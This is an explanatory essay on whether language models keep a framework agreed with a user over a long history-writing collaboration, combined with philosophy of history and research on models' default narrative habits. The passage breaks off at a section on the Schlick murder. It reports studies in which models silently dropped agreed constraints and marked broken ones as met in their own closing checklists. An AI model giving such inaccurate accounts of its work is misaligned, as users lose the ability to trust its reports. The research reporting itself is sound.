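# Holding an agreed methodological framework across a long AI collaboration

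## What does it mean for a model to hold a framework agreed with a user?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then tune it to answer messages, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude let people chat with it. Some historians and other researchers use these models over days or weeks to draft chapters or classify documents. They often begin by deciding how to interpret the material. A historian might want a behaviorist account, which reports what people did, said or wrote and leaves out inner states that no source records. Or the historian might want a procedural account, which describes events as a sequence of steps and states who took each one and under which rule. Theorists of history have long argued over the drawbacks of each choice.

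A set of rules like this is a methodological framework, which fixes what counts as evidence, what a writer may say about it, and in what form. It is easy to get a model to accept a framework, but harder to know forty messages later whether the text still satisfies the rules or the model has gone back to its default, which is what it writes when nobody has set a framework. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the word "default" in nearly the same sense. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", the model's best guess where nobody has stated a preference, and lists tone, depth, format and even point of view among the things a user may change. A behaviorist history is well within that range.

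### The bank-run example

Suppose a historian and a model spend six weeks writing a twelve-chapter book about a run on a savings bank, when depositors queue to take out money faster than the bank can pay it. In the first message the historian sets four rules, and the model accepts them.

- R1: Report what the sources say people did, said or wrote.
- R2: Give no one a thought, feeling or motive, except as someone's recorded words.
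- R3: Tell each decision as steps.
- R4: Say nothing that the participants could not yet know.

This sentence follows the rules: "At ten on Tuesday the chairman, under article 9 of the bank's statutes, ordered the cashier to limit each withdrawal to five pounds; the cashier posted the order at eleven, and a baker in the queue told a constable, who wrote it down, that he 'feared for every penny'." The fear appears only as the baker's words, which the constable recorded.

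This sentence breaks two of the agreed rules: "On Tuesday terrified depositors crowded the counter, three days before the bank closed for good." No source records the terror, so "terrified" breaks R2. Nobody in the queue on Tuesday could know the bank would close on Friday, so the second half breaks R4. Both halves may well be true, and an ordinary popular history would include them.

R2 and R4 are prohibitions, while R3 is a requirement. An editor can catch a breach of R2 by pointing at a word, but to catch a breach of R3, the editor has to know that a step is missing.

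### Instructions, personas and facts

A single instruction such as "Use British spelling" affects a few words per page, and a spell-checker can check compliance. R2 applies to every sentence and requires a judgement each time. "The depositors ran" reports behaviour, but "The depositors panicked" probably does not. "The directors refused to open the books" falls in between, because refusing is an act that also implies a will, and the historian who wrote R2 may never have thought about the word "refused".

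Most of the experimental evidence concerns rules that, like spelling rules, are easy to check. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) asked models for exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words, then pushed against those limits turn by turn. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each, all written so that a reader could check them from the proposal alone. Tests like these can show a model dropping a plain rule, but not how it handles a term like "refused".

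A persona is a character or manner of speaking that the model takes on. A model told to write as a dry Victorian archivist can stay in character while breaking the framework by stating that the directors dreaded Wednesday. A model writing as a chatty narrator can still follow all four rules. Experiments on whether models stay in character are therefore only indirect evidence of whether they keep to a framework.

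Holding a framework also differs from remembering a fact. If the historian mentions that the bank had 4,100 depositors, the model needs that number only when the subject comes up, but R2 has to shape even paragraphs in which nobody mentions it. It therefore helps to measure recall, the ability to restate the framework correctly when asked, separately from adherence, the degree to which a text satisfies the framework's rules. Kruthof did this and found that models restated constraints almost perfectly while their proposals no longer met them.

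### Where the agreement is kept

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can take only a limited number into account at once. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops Claude, defines this limit, the context window, as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a reply, including the reply itself. Several recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and others have 200,000. A book of twelve 8,000-word chapters is very roughly 130,000 tokens, so three full drafts exceed the smaller window but fill less than half of the larger one, not counting any sources the user pastes in.

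A system prompt usually comes before the conversation. It contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, and the user may never see it. The historian normally gives their rules later, in an ordinary user message.

At each turn, the software sends the model the system prompt, every earlier message and reply that still fits in the context window, and the new message. It then adds the model's reply to the conversation and resends the conversation at the next turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* and OpenAI's developer documentation both call this arrangement "stateless". Both companies can also store a conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier input again in a chain of stored replies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls such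 models "memory-less functions" and uses the formula *f*(*p*) → *a*: the answer *a* depends on the prompt *p*, and the model carries nothing over from one call to the next.

So the agreement of week one exists only as text. Anthropic tells developers that they can write Claude's earlier replies in a conversation themselves. If a developer invents the reply "Agreed, I will follow R1 to R4", the model has no other record to check it against.

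In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hold a commitment they have not written down. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number and in separate conversations. If a model has fixed on a number before the question comes, its probabilities of answering yes for the ten numbers must add up to 1. For eleven of the models the sum was below 0.1, because they said no to nearly everything. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, but this changed to 2.18 when the range was three numbers and 0 when it was thirty.

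Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues proved a related result in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026). Suppose a model is hosting a game of hangman, the board shows "_able", and the player guesses C. The correct answer is yes if the secret word is "cable" and no if it is "table", but the visible conversation is identical in both cases. A model that works only from that conversation is equally likely to say yes in both cases, so it cannot be reliably right in both. They documented the failure in ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving the model a private notebook, which the software updated and put back into the prompt at every turn, restored consistency.

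The model can see R1 to R4, so the two results apply only to the judgements that the rules call for. If the model treated "refused" as behaviour in chapter two and never said so, it has no record of that decision by chapter seven. It has to decide again from the rules and whatever chapters it can still see, and it may decide differently. Newer systems reduce this problem slightly. Anthropic now keeps the text of a model's earlier reasoning in the context window by default for many of its models, and Baldelli and colleagues found that keeping all of it is enough in principle, though the text grows fast.

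Writing a commitment down doesn't guarantee that a model will keep it, either. In a second game, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o secretly pick an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things by properties such as weight and length. It finished without contradicting itself in 13.5 percent of runs. When the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the figure rose to 27.5 percent. GPT-4o is an old model, and comparing weights is a different task from writing history, but a model can evidently still make many errors when the information it needs is in the visible text.

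The exception is a store supplied by a tool. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model asks to create or open files, the developer's software does so, and in a later session the model looks through the files before it starts work. The tool comes with a standing warning to the model that it may lose any progress it has not recorded there. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) similarly describes most "memory" features as notes that software keeps outside the model and puts back into the prompt, which it considers retrieval rather than retention. R2 can reach a new session this way if someone or something wrote it into the file, but it again arrives as text in a window.

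Users do not always know this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports a programmer who opened a new chat with "code that you and i were working on earlier", pasted in a script, and objected when the model described it in general terms. The model asked for more detail without directly telling the programmer that it had no memory of the earlier problem. A historian who starts a fresh chat in week three with "carry on under our rules" makes the same mistake, and may get back a fluent chapter written without those rules.

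Even within one conversation, a model can lose the opening messages, including any framework agreed there. When the context window fills, some services replace the older messages with a summary (known as compaction), and others cut them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, states that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations in favour of the newest and most relevant material, and that the user may not be aware of it.

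A model holds a framework if the chapters it writes keep following the rules. The historian doesn't need to settle whether anything inside the model corresponds to having agreed.

### Four outcomes

In week five, the historian asks for chapter nine, in which the directors vote to close the bank. The minutes record the vote, but no source gives a reason for it.

The model adheres to the framework if it reports the motion, the order of speakers and the count, and leaves the reason blank. In a silent departure, it writes that the directors had lost their nerve and hands over the chapter without saying that this breaks a rule. In open renegotiation, it tells the historian before drafting that R2 leaves the vote unexplained, and proposes a paragraph of conjecture marked as such. If the historian has written, "In this chapter you can suggest motives," then the sentence about lost nerve is a change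 the user asked for, and the model is not at fault. Nobody can score a chapter for adherence without the conversation that produced it, because the same words can break the framework or follow the user's instructions.

OpenAI's published rules cover two of these cases. Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source if the two conflict, and a model that cannot carry out an instruction should be explicit about it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 revision with a new section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". These documents describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the models do not always behave that way.

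Real requests are often less explicit than "you can suggest motives". If the historian writes "make chapter nine more gripping", R2 probably still applies, but the easiest way to make a bank's closure gripping is to describe what the directors felt. Kruthof used prompts like "Make it more novel" and concedes that some of the resulting departures may be adaptation to the latest request. If the model states how it has understood the request, the historian can at least correct it.

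Open renegotiation was very rare in that experiment. Kruthof used a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output, to check the work of five commercial models against their constraints. It marked 282 of 4,658 checks, about 6 percent, as stretched or violated. In 257 of these, the model's final message mentioned the constraint but departed from it anyway. In two, the model openly renegotiated. Kruthof calls only the remaining 23 "silent" because the final message did not mention the constraint, mostly because it hit a length limit. In the wider sense used above, the 257 were also silent, since the models flagged none of their departures. When a model's own closing checklist included the broken constraint, the model nearly always marked it as met.

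The prompts had asked for those checklists, the conversations lasted six turns, and the constraints concerned matters such as budgets and sample sizes, so a historian can learn little from the proportions. The pattern is more worrying, because a model can apparently append "R2: observed" to a chapter that breaks that rule by calling the depositors terrified.

Drift is a departure that grows over a conversation, whether or not it leads back to the default. Dongre and colleagues call it a "slow erosion of intent" and give the example of a summarizer that gradually loses the tone its user asked for. Drift is hard to catch because no single step looks like a mistake. Kruthof makes a similar point about research plans. Faulty code fails a test, but a plan that quietly exceeds its budget "reads as complete". Histories also lack a test that would expose such errors.

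This misleads the reader. Someone who has read six chapters written under R2 has learned that the book describes a person as afraid only when someone at the time said so and it was written down. In chapter eight, the same word may rest only on the model's sense of how such a scene usually goes, but the reader will trust it just as much. "Terrified" is a plausible word for people about to lose their savings, so the historian would have to go back to the constable's notebook to find out that it has no source.

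## What does a historian commit to by choosing a behaviorist or procedural account?

The bank-run book would lose much more by leaving out why the directors voted to close the bank than by leaving out the word "terrified". Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether an account that doesn't explain why people acted still counts as history.

### The inside of an event

The best-known argument that it does not count comes from R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher who was also a historian of Rome and a practising archaeologist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006). In *The Idea of History*, published posthumously in 1946, Collingwood separates the outside of an event from its inside. The outside is whatever a writer can describe "in terms of bodies and their movements", such as Caesar and some other men crossing the Rubicon on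 a certain date. The inside is what a writer can describe only in terms of thought, such as Caesar's defiance of Republican law. An action has both, and Collingwood argues that the historian may start from the outside but "can never end there".

On this view, "why" means something different in history from what it means in chemistry. To ask why a piece of litmus paper turned pink is to ask on what kinds of occasion litmus paper turns pink, whereas to ask why Brutus stabbed Caesar is to ask what Brutus thought that made him decide to do it. Once the historian has found that thought, he has no further causes to look for, because "when he knows what happened, he already knows why it happened."

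For Collingwood, the historian finds the thought by thinking it again, which he calls re-enactment. One of his examples is an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman imperial laws. A scholar who can translate the edict knows the words but not yet their historical meaning. To understand that, he argues, the scholar has to picture the situation as the emperor saw it, work out the possible ways of dealing with it and the reasons for each, and so repeat the emperor's process of deciding. In chapter nine of the bank-run book, the minutes record a vote to close, and no source gives a reason. Collingwood's historian would begin with the cash left in the vault and ask what else the directors could have done. R2 admits a motive only as someone's recorded words, so a historian following it would report the vote without giving a motive.

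Collingwood supports popular history less than one might expect. He excludes from history whatever people do out of mere impulse or appetite. He also thinks that a thought can return after its moment has passed, but a feeling can't. A modern reader who follows Euclid's proof, for example, performs the same act of thought that Euclid did. So he would defend a chapter on the directors' reasoning, but probably not one on the depositors' terror.

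### Explaining by laws instead

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, offered a way to answer "why" without reconstructing anyone's thoughts. In "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942), he divided an explanation into two sets of statements. The first set reports that certain events, C1 to Cn, happened at certain times and places. The second contains general laws supported by good evidence. Together, the two sets must logically entail that the event to be explained, E, happened. An explanation of this type for the bank run might go as follows.

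- C1: At eleven on Tuesday the cashier posted a notice limiting withdrawals to five pounds.
- C2: People in the queue could read it.
- L: Whenever a bank limits withdrawals in plain view of its depositors, more of them come to withdraw.
- E: More depositors came on Tuesday afternoon.

These four lines mention no thoughts or feelings, so a behaviorist could use them all. Hempel knew that historians hardly ever write this way. He thought the law is often too familiar to mention or too hard to state exactly, so the historian gives only an "explanation sketch" for further research to fill in. Imagining oneself in another person's place may suggest a law, but it does not show that the law is true. A historian who cannot imagine being paranoid may still use abnormal psychology to explain a paranoid ruler's conduct. Hempel did not mind whether empathy or a "strictly behaviouristic procedure" had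 suggested the law, as long as the evidence supported it.

The weak point is L. Suppose the historian learns of another bank where a limit on withdrawals sent everybody home. L is now false, yet the historian may reasonably still believe that the notice brought people in on this Tuesday, so the explanation did not depend on L. William Dray, a philosopher at Toronto, turned this kind of case into a dilemma in the chapter *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*. One response is to make the law more general. Hempel had explained why farmers left the Dust Bowl for California by saying that populations tend to move to places with better living conditions, but a law that general rules out almost nothing. The other response is to add "usually". Then the law no longer explains the single case, because it would fit equally well with a queue that stayed the same length. Anyone who plans to replace motives with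 laws takes on this problem too.

Later in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), Dray describes what he thinks historians do instead of applying laws, which he calls rational explanation. In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV withdrew military pressure from Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan explained the withdrawal by reconstructing Louis's calculation that if William landed, England would fall into a long civil war and Louis could meanwhile conquer Europe at leisure. Louis miscalculated, but given what he believed, pulling back was "the thing to have done", and a reader who sees that has understood the action. The historian keeps adding the agent's beliefs, aims and principles until the action makes sense. Trevelyan's explanation could still stand if another king in Louis's position had acted differently, whereas an explanation that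 applied a law could not.

Dray also holds that the historian must be able to see why the reasons an agent gave were reasons, at least from the agent's point of view. Recording them is not enough. Suppose the historian found a letter in which a director wrote that the bank had closed to protect the small depositor. Under R2, the historian would quote the letter without examining the reason. A historian following Dray would ask whether closing could have looked like protection to someone who knew what the directors knew on the day of the vote.

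Some philosophers suspected that this method allowed historians to pad thin evidence with imagination. Dray answered that a historian who wants to understand Disraeli reads his dispatches, letters and speeches, and that a new document can always upset the result. This is a good answer for Disraeli, but Dray concedes that historians start from their own or their society's idea of sensible conduct, and depart from it only when they have positive evidence that the agent thought differently. When only a set of minutes survives, historians have very little evidence to correct that starting point and are likely to conclude that the directors thought much as they do themselves, so R2 is easiest to defend when the record is thin.

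### The case for leaving motives out

Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher at Duke University, makes a far more sweeping case. In *Why most narrative history is wrong*, Rosenberg (2018) grants that historians can establish true chronologies and that a biographer can get every fact of a life right, but argues that they get wrong why people did what they did. Explaining an action by its motive means attributing a belief and a desire to someone, and in *The Trouble With Narrative History* Rosenberg argues that neuroscience has shown beliefs and desires to be convenient fictions. A belief is always about something, such as a bank being sound. Rosenberg finds nothing in the brain that is about anything in this way, so in his view no fact could make one account of a person's motives right and a rival account wrong.

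Rosenberg's second argument is based on the discipline's record. Scientific explanations of the same thing tend to converge over time. More than two centuries after Gibbon, historians still disagree about why the Roman Empire fell, and Rosenberg notes that their disputes over Gibbon's answer have not depended on new evidence. He thinks this criticism does not apply to most academic history, because professors seldom explain events by telling stories about individuals.

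The argument from neuroscience seems to rule out more than history. A review of *How History Gets Things Wrong*, the book from which both of Rosenberg's articles come, points out that if no thought is about anything, then neither are the sentences in Rosenberg's book, and science fails along with history. The reviewer also doubts that historians were ever making claims about brains. If facts make a narrative true, they are facts about society, policies and institutions. Douma (2018), in *Book Review Alex Rosenberg How History Gets Things Wrong*, complains that the book does not really explain how historians get specific things wrong.

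A further difficulty is that the replacement Rosenberg recommends relies on the expectations and desires he wanted to remove. To understand a central bank, he writes, one should study reserve requirements and the quantity theory of money, and one can skip the biographies of its founders. Yet he describes economics as explaining choices by people's current expectations and desires. Economists explain bank runs this way when they say that depositors withdraw because they expect others to.

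The argument from disagreement is stronger, and it does not depend on neuroscience. One historian will write that the directors had lost their nerve and another that they were protecting their friends, and the minutes are compatible with both. A historian can adopt R2 for that reason alone. But R2 leaves the historian with a chronology, which Rosenberg does not count as an explanation, and Collingwood, Hempel and Dray would agree.

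How much a historian loses by adopting R2 depends on the subject. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, describes in *Actor-centered history* (2013) a kind of history that explains an epoch by what people thought, believed and wanted, and the conditions in which they did so. His example is Bracher's work on how antidemocratic ideologies developed in Germany and elsewhere after 1848, and R2 would leave very little of that except quotations. A history of a week at a savings bank would lose less. Historians can also value rigour without adopting R2. Førland, in *Values, Objectivity, and Explanation in Historiography* (2017), defends objectivity at length and still admits explanations by intention alongside structural and functional ones. So R2 makes more sense as a decision about one book and its sources than as a general theory of what historians can know.

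### "Behavioral" and "behaviorist"

Despite its title, Robert Berkhofer's *A Behavioral Approach to Historical Analysis* (1969) includes much that R2 excludes. In the 1973 review essay *Historians and Mirrors*, Brichford says Berkhofer wants historians to be "objective observers" who borrow their categories from the behavioral sciences. But his central category is culture, which he defines as "empirically established shared ideation", meaning ideas that a historian can show a group held in common. He wants historians to study those ideas along with social practices.

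Berkhofer admits the actors' own understanding of their world only if the historian establishes it from evidence, and mainly as something a group shared. He could write that the townspeople took a limit on withdrawals as a sign of ruin if sermons and newspapers of the time showed it. Under R2, the historian could only quote the sermons. Other historians who looked to the social sciences also kept motives. *History as Social Science*, from the American Social Science Research Council, describes techniques for verifying evidence as a way to understand people's motivations and behavior.

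Psychological behaviorism is a separate theory about what causes behavior. Psychologists such as John B. Watson and B. F. Skinner tried to explain what people and animals do by stimuli and past rewards, without appeal to inner states. Opinions on the theory vary; Ayers (1984), in a philosophy thesis, judged its explanations correct but limited as an approach to human action. R2 does not commit a historian to any part of this theory. The historian may be sure that the directors had reasons, and even privately guess at them, but still decline to print a reason without a source.

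### Can a writer name an act without naming an intention?

A man drops an envelope into a box. A historian could write that he was "mailing a letter" or, if the envelope held a call to arms, that he was "fomenting a revolution". His hand moves the same way in both cases. If the right description depends on what the man meant, then the historian attributes an intention to him by choosing a verb, even before discussing his motives. Similarly, a woman who pushes her passbook across a bank counter may be "withdrawing five pounds", "joining the run" or "abandoning the bank".

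This is the hardest objection a behaviorist faces, and describing only movements does not answer it. "The chairman's hand moved a pen across paper" describes only the outside of an event, in Collingwood's sense, and no one could follow a book written like that. Even the sentence given earlier as a model of following the rules has a chairman who "ordered" something and a baker who "told" a constable. Both verbs imply that the speaker meant something by the words. A behaviorist should admit at once that the account contains more than movements.

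The best reply is that public convention settles what many acts are. Under the bank's rules, a depositor who signs a slip and receives the money has made a withdrawal, whether the depositor was frightened, was copying a neighbor or needed rent money. An instruction from a chairman with the authority to give it is an order, whatever he privately hoped. "Mailing a letter" works in much the same way and assumes little more than that the man knew what a mailbox was for. "Fomenting a revolution" requires either a further aim, for which the historian needs a source, or a later uprising, which the historian knows about only in hindsight. Both descriptions involve some intention, but a reader can check "mailing a letter" from the act and its setting.

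A behaviorist can also say that critics read too much purpose into ordinary conduct. In *Action and its causes*, Little lists behavior that falls short of deliberate action or differs from it: following a script, obeying under coercion, acting on impulse, playing a role. The cashier who posts a notice because the chairman told him to may have no purpose worth reporting. But Little still defines an action as behavior that comes from a person's mentality, so his list reduces the intention a verb implies but does not eliminate it.

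The last resort is to use the participants' own word. If the constable's notebook has "disturbance", the historian can write that the constable called it a disturbance. That is safe under R1, but a historian who does it on every page will end up describing the crowd as the police saw it.

The revised R2 excludes any thought, feeling or motive beyond what the public meaning of an act requires. It can now handle the verb "refused", which caused problems before. Directors refused to open the books if a depositor asked to see them and the directors said no. But if the books stayed shut and nobody had asked to see them, writing "refused" would attribute an intention to the directors that no source records.

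### What a procedural account adds and leaves out

Under R3, the historian describes each decision as a series of steps. Political scientists have a method for this called process tracing. Alexander George and Andrew Bennett's *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005) describes it as an attempt to identify the chain of events that connects a supposed cause to an outcome. The researcher lists the steps that must have happened in between if the explanation is right, then looks for the evidence each step should have left.

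Suppose the historian suspects that Tuesday's limit on withdrawals led to the vote to close. For that to be true, the directors must have heard before they voted that the queue had grown since the notice went up. If the minutes show that they voted before anyone reported on the queue, the explanation is much less likely. If a report did come first, the explanation survives but gains little support, since the directors may have ignored the report. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, called this a hoop test, because a hypothesis has to jump through the hoop to remain under consideration. He used "smoking gun" for evidence that a hypothesis doesn't need but that nearly confirms it when found, such as a written motion to close "on account of the crowds since the notice".

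Institutional historians work with similar material but ask who had the power to decide, under which rule and in what order. The answers can explain behavior that seems to come from character. If the bank's statutes required three days' notice for a vote to close, the gap between Tuesday and Friday came from the statutes, and a historian who attributed it to the directors' hesitation would be wrong.

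Minutes, however, record the formal steps. If the directors settled the matter over dinner on Wednesday, a faithful procedural account will describe Friday's motion, debate and count but miss the decision. Depositors hold no office, so they tend to appear only as a queue. The phrase "the board resolved" can also mislead, because it treats nine people as one agent. Førland allows such plural subjects but thinks explanations should ultimately come down to individuals, and keeps higher-level explanations for cases where there is a practical justification.

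A rule seldom explains why anyone used it. Article 9 allowed the chairman to limit withdrawals but did not require him to, and another chairman with the same article might have paid everyone in full. Bevir and Rhodes, in *Routledge Handbook of Interpretive Political Science*, hold that political scientists cannot properly discuss actions and institutions without considering what the actors intended. Collingwood made the same point about the emperor's edict, arguing that someone who knows only a rule's text and date does not know the intention behind it.

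For the bank-run historian, R2 and R3 are therefore harder to reconcile than they first appear. The obvious missing step between the notice at eleven and the longer queue at noon is that people read the notice and drew a conclusion from it. R3 requires that step, but R2 excludes it unless somebody wrote it down. The honest course is to give both times and leave the gap visible.

### Hindsight and plot

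Arthur Danto, an American philosopher, thought that narrative sentences set historical writing apart. In the definition quoted in *Danto's Dialectic*, these sentences "refer to at least two time-separated events" but describe only the earliest. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes an event in 1618 and refers to a war that lasted until 1648. As *What did Danto show?* explains, nobody could have made that statement in 1618.

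Danto sharpened the point with an imaginary witness, the Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down instantly. The Chronicler would have a perfect record of 1618 but still could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun. Paul Roth draws the general lesson that some statements that are true of a time cannot be known, or even stated, at that time. The thought experiment also shows that hindsight and inner states are separate problems, because the Chronicler knows everyone's motives, which a behaviorist gives up, but lacks the knowledge of later events that most historians rely on throughout their work.

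R4 turns the historian into something like a Chronicler who can't read minds. It excludes "three days before the bank closed for good". It also excludes "the run began at ten on Tuesday", because only the crowds that came later made the few people at the door at ten the beginning of a run. It often excludes "first", "last" and "turning point" for the same reason. It also affects statements of cause, since "the notice brought down the bank" describes Tuesday's notice by referring to Friday's closure. The historian can recover some of these statements by waiting until the chapter on Friday, when both events are in the past, and can then quote a director who blames Tuesday's notice.

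Hempel's laws would not replace what a historian loses by choosing a behaviorist or procedural account. According to *Acts, Events, and Stories*, Danto held that explanations by law and by narrative are logically compatible but use incommensurable schemes.

While Danto looked at sentences, Hayden White, an American historian and theorist, looked at whole books. In *Metahistory* (1973) he argued that historians give events meaning by the kind of story they make of them, which he called emplotment, and that the main kinds are romance, tragedy, comedy and satire. The bank's week could be told as any of these. It is a tragedy if an upright chairman brings on the ruin he is trying to prevent, a comedy if the town is reconciled and founds a better bank, a romance if a stubborn cashier gets the small depositors paid, and a satire if the directors pass a series of correct resolutions that make no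 difference. All four books could contain the same dated and sourced facts.

The plot may still be more than decoration. *Knowledge and Narrative*, a recent short book on historical method, treats narrative as a way of knowing. The historian redescribes events under a thesis, which gives them a beginning, a middle and an end, and a reader can argue with that thesis. But a historian who chose a procedural account to stay neutral should notice how close R3 comes to satire. Pages of proper motions and seconded amendments, followed by a locked door, will read as irony even if the author intended none.

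Some writing does avoid both hindsight and plot. White discussed the medieval *Annals of Saint Gall*, which list the years in order, some with a few words about an event such as a hard winter or a flood, and others with nothing. Few readers would call that an explanation, and even there somebody decided that the flood was worth a line. The bank-run historian has made many more choices, including to write about this bank, to start on a Tuesday, and to put the closure in chapter nine of twelve, and all of them depend on knowing how the week ended. A historian can therefore keep hindsight out of the sentences but not out of the selection, so R4 is workable only as a rule about sentences.

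### The marks of a breach

To check whether a chapter has kept to the framework, a reader can look for mental-state verbs, hindsight, plot-like structure and unsupported causal claims. The sentence "At eleven on Tuesday the cashier posted the order" breaks no rule if the notice itself survives with the time on it. Each version below adds one fault.

| Mark | The sentence with the fault | What to ask |
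|---|---|---|
| Verb of mind | "At eleven on Tuesday the cashier, dreading the crowd, posted the order." | Who recorded the dread? |
| Hindsight | "At eleven on Tuesday the cashier posted the last order he would ever post." | Could anyone have written this at eleven on Tuesday? |
| Plot shape | "At eleven on Tuesday the cashier posted the order, and the curtain rose on a tragedy." | What would a source have to contain to support the second half? |
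| Unsupported cause | "At eleven on Tuesday the cashier posted the order, which drove a hundred more people to the counter." | Which source connects the order with the hundred people? |

Verbs of mind are the easiest to find, because a list of words such as "hoped", "feared" and "realized" will catch most of them, but the list will miss adverbs. Dray picks out a sentence by the historian Ramsay Muir in which George III "naturally" chose Shelburne over the Whigs he hated. The adverb suggests that anyone with the king's memories would have done the same, and that from his point of view it was the right thing to do. A search for verbs of mind would likewise miss "The directors naturally turned to article 9", even though the sentence gives the directors a reason.

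A historian can imply an unsupported cause without using a causal word, as in "The cashier posted the order. By noon the queue had doubled." Even if each sentence has a source, nearly every reader will conclude that the order doubled the queue. The historian has to decide whether to separate the two facts or add that no record connects them.

Plot shape is the hardest mark to catch because it often shows only across chapters, when every chapter closes on an ominous detail. It is also the only mark that none of the four rules covers directly. The curtain in the table breaks R4, because nobody at eleven on Tuesday knew that a tragedy was coming, but a book can build toward disaster through the order of its scenes even if every sentence follows R1 to R4. A historian who wants to prevent that needs a fifth rule, such as ending each chapter where the day's records end.

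## What narrative habits do models show by default?

The model might later go back to writing as it would have if the historian had asked for a chapter on the week the bank closed without sending R1 to R4. Anyone watching for a relapse needs to know what such a chapter looks like. Three habits would damage the bank-run book: shaping events into a plot, supplying motives and feelings that no source records, and judging a moment by what happened afterwards. The evidence for these habits is uneven, because researchers who study how models tell stories have mostly studied fiction. In their survey of the field, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) find that work on generating narratives lags behind work on understanding them, partly because it has explored non-fiction less.

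### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for a "1500 word potential American story". They sent the request 50 times for each of 236 countries, changing only the nationality, and collected 11,800 stories.

In the usual American story, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and returns to her small hometown. An elderly neighbour or childhood friend tells her that people are moving away, or that a developer wants to pull down the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories, a village girl walks into the forest and meets spirits who warn her of the threat. In one Ghanaian story, young people have forgotten the traditional dances because of their smartphones, and the protagonist teaches them the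 dances at a festival. Some Indian heroines leave their village to get an education, but many come back. Fjords and olive trees appear in the settings where one would expect them. Romance is almost absent, and real conflicts are softened.

The sentence about "terrified depositors" may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would write about the bank. This plot is closest to comedy among Hayden White's kinds of plot. A model that followed it would be more likely to soften the closure than to darken it, perhaps with a last paragraph in which neighbours lend each other rent money. A historian who checks only for melodrama would miss this softening.

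Models also use stock plots in stories about migrants. When users ask ChatGPT and Gemini for stories about noncitizens in the United States, both tend to write a hero's journey in which the newcomer overcomes obstacles and ends up settled and happy. Ghosal (2026), in *Automating victimhood in rage baits*, studied stories meant to make readers angry about migrants, which ChatGPT wrote in English and Bengali under six kinds of prompt. Ghosal calls the recurring pattern "overnarration", in which the story piles up similar episodes, with little causal connection, until the reader is convinced that a character is innocent or corrupt. A procedural account could easily have the same fault. If it listed five occasions on which the directors turned a depositor away, each with its date and source, it would satisfy R3 but still read as an indictment.

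All of these prompts left the model to invent the events, whereas the bank's historian supplies the minutes. One experiment suggests that this difference matters. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models a shuffled list of 200 rules for a story and told them to pick 20. Over 2,880 runs, the models picked rules about style 1.78 times as often as rules about events, and picked rules about characters no more often than rules about events. When told to be creative, they picked event rules 19 percent less often than under a basic instruction, but picked style rules about as often.

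If the models strongly tended towards one plot, we might expect event rules to do better than this. The small-town story may just be what gpt-4o-mini wrote when it wasn't given the events. That would be good news for a historian whose sources fix the events. But choosing rules from a list is very different from writing a chapter, and a model could still impose a shape through tone, for example by adding an ominous last line without inventing any event.

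Whether plots from fiction carry over into other prose is disputed. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, argue that they do. Most of the text that models learn from was written to hold a reader's attention, so on this view heroes, tension and resolution should appear even where nobody asked for a story. They review other people's experiments and add no new measurements. They also raise a serious objection. After the first stage of training, developers retrain a model on human judgements of what makes a good answer, so it is hard to attribute any habit to the original stories. The bank's historian needs to know whether the habit appears in historical prose, whatever its cause.

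The best evidence that it does comes from accounts of the Holocaust. In a chapter of Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues' *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (2026), Todd Presner's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that models often get well-documented events right but tend to give atrocities a redemptive ending, which it calls an "optimism bias". Its examples include tidy moral lessons and stock phrases such as "humanity's darkest chapter" and "beacon of hope". The small-town stories also end in repair.

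The chapter describes these patterns without counting them, and the Holocaust is a special case. Schools, museums and politicians have drawn lessons from it for decades, so models have many redemptive endings to copy. Far fewer people have drawn lessons from the failure of a provincial savings bank. The tendency of models to shape events into plots is therefore well documented for fiction and credible for famous atrocities, but it remains an inference for an obscure week in a bank's history.

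### Motives, supplied and missing

The murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick provides a test of how models handle a disputed motive. Johann Nelböck, a former student, shot him in Vienna in June 1936. In *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025) built a game around the case and exhibited it in Vienna for two months. Five models took turns as narrator, and players travelled back in time to find out why Schlick died. The prompt told each model to stay as close as possible to the facts, keep a sober tone, and include the various factors that could have led to the murder.

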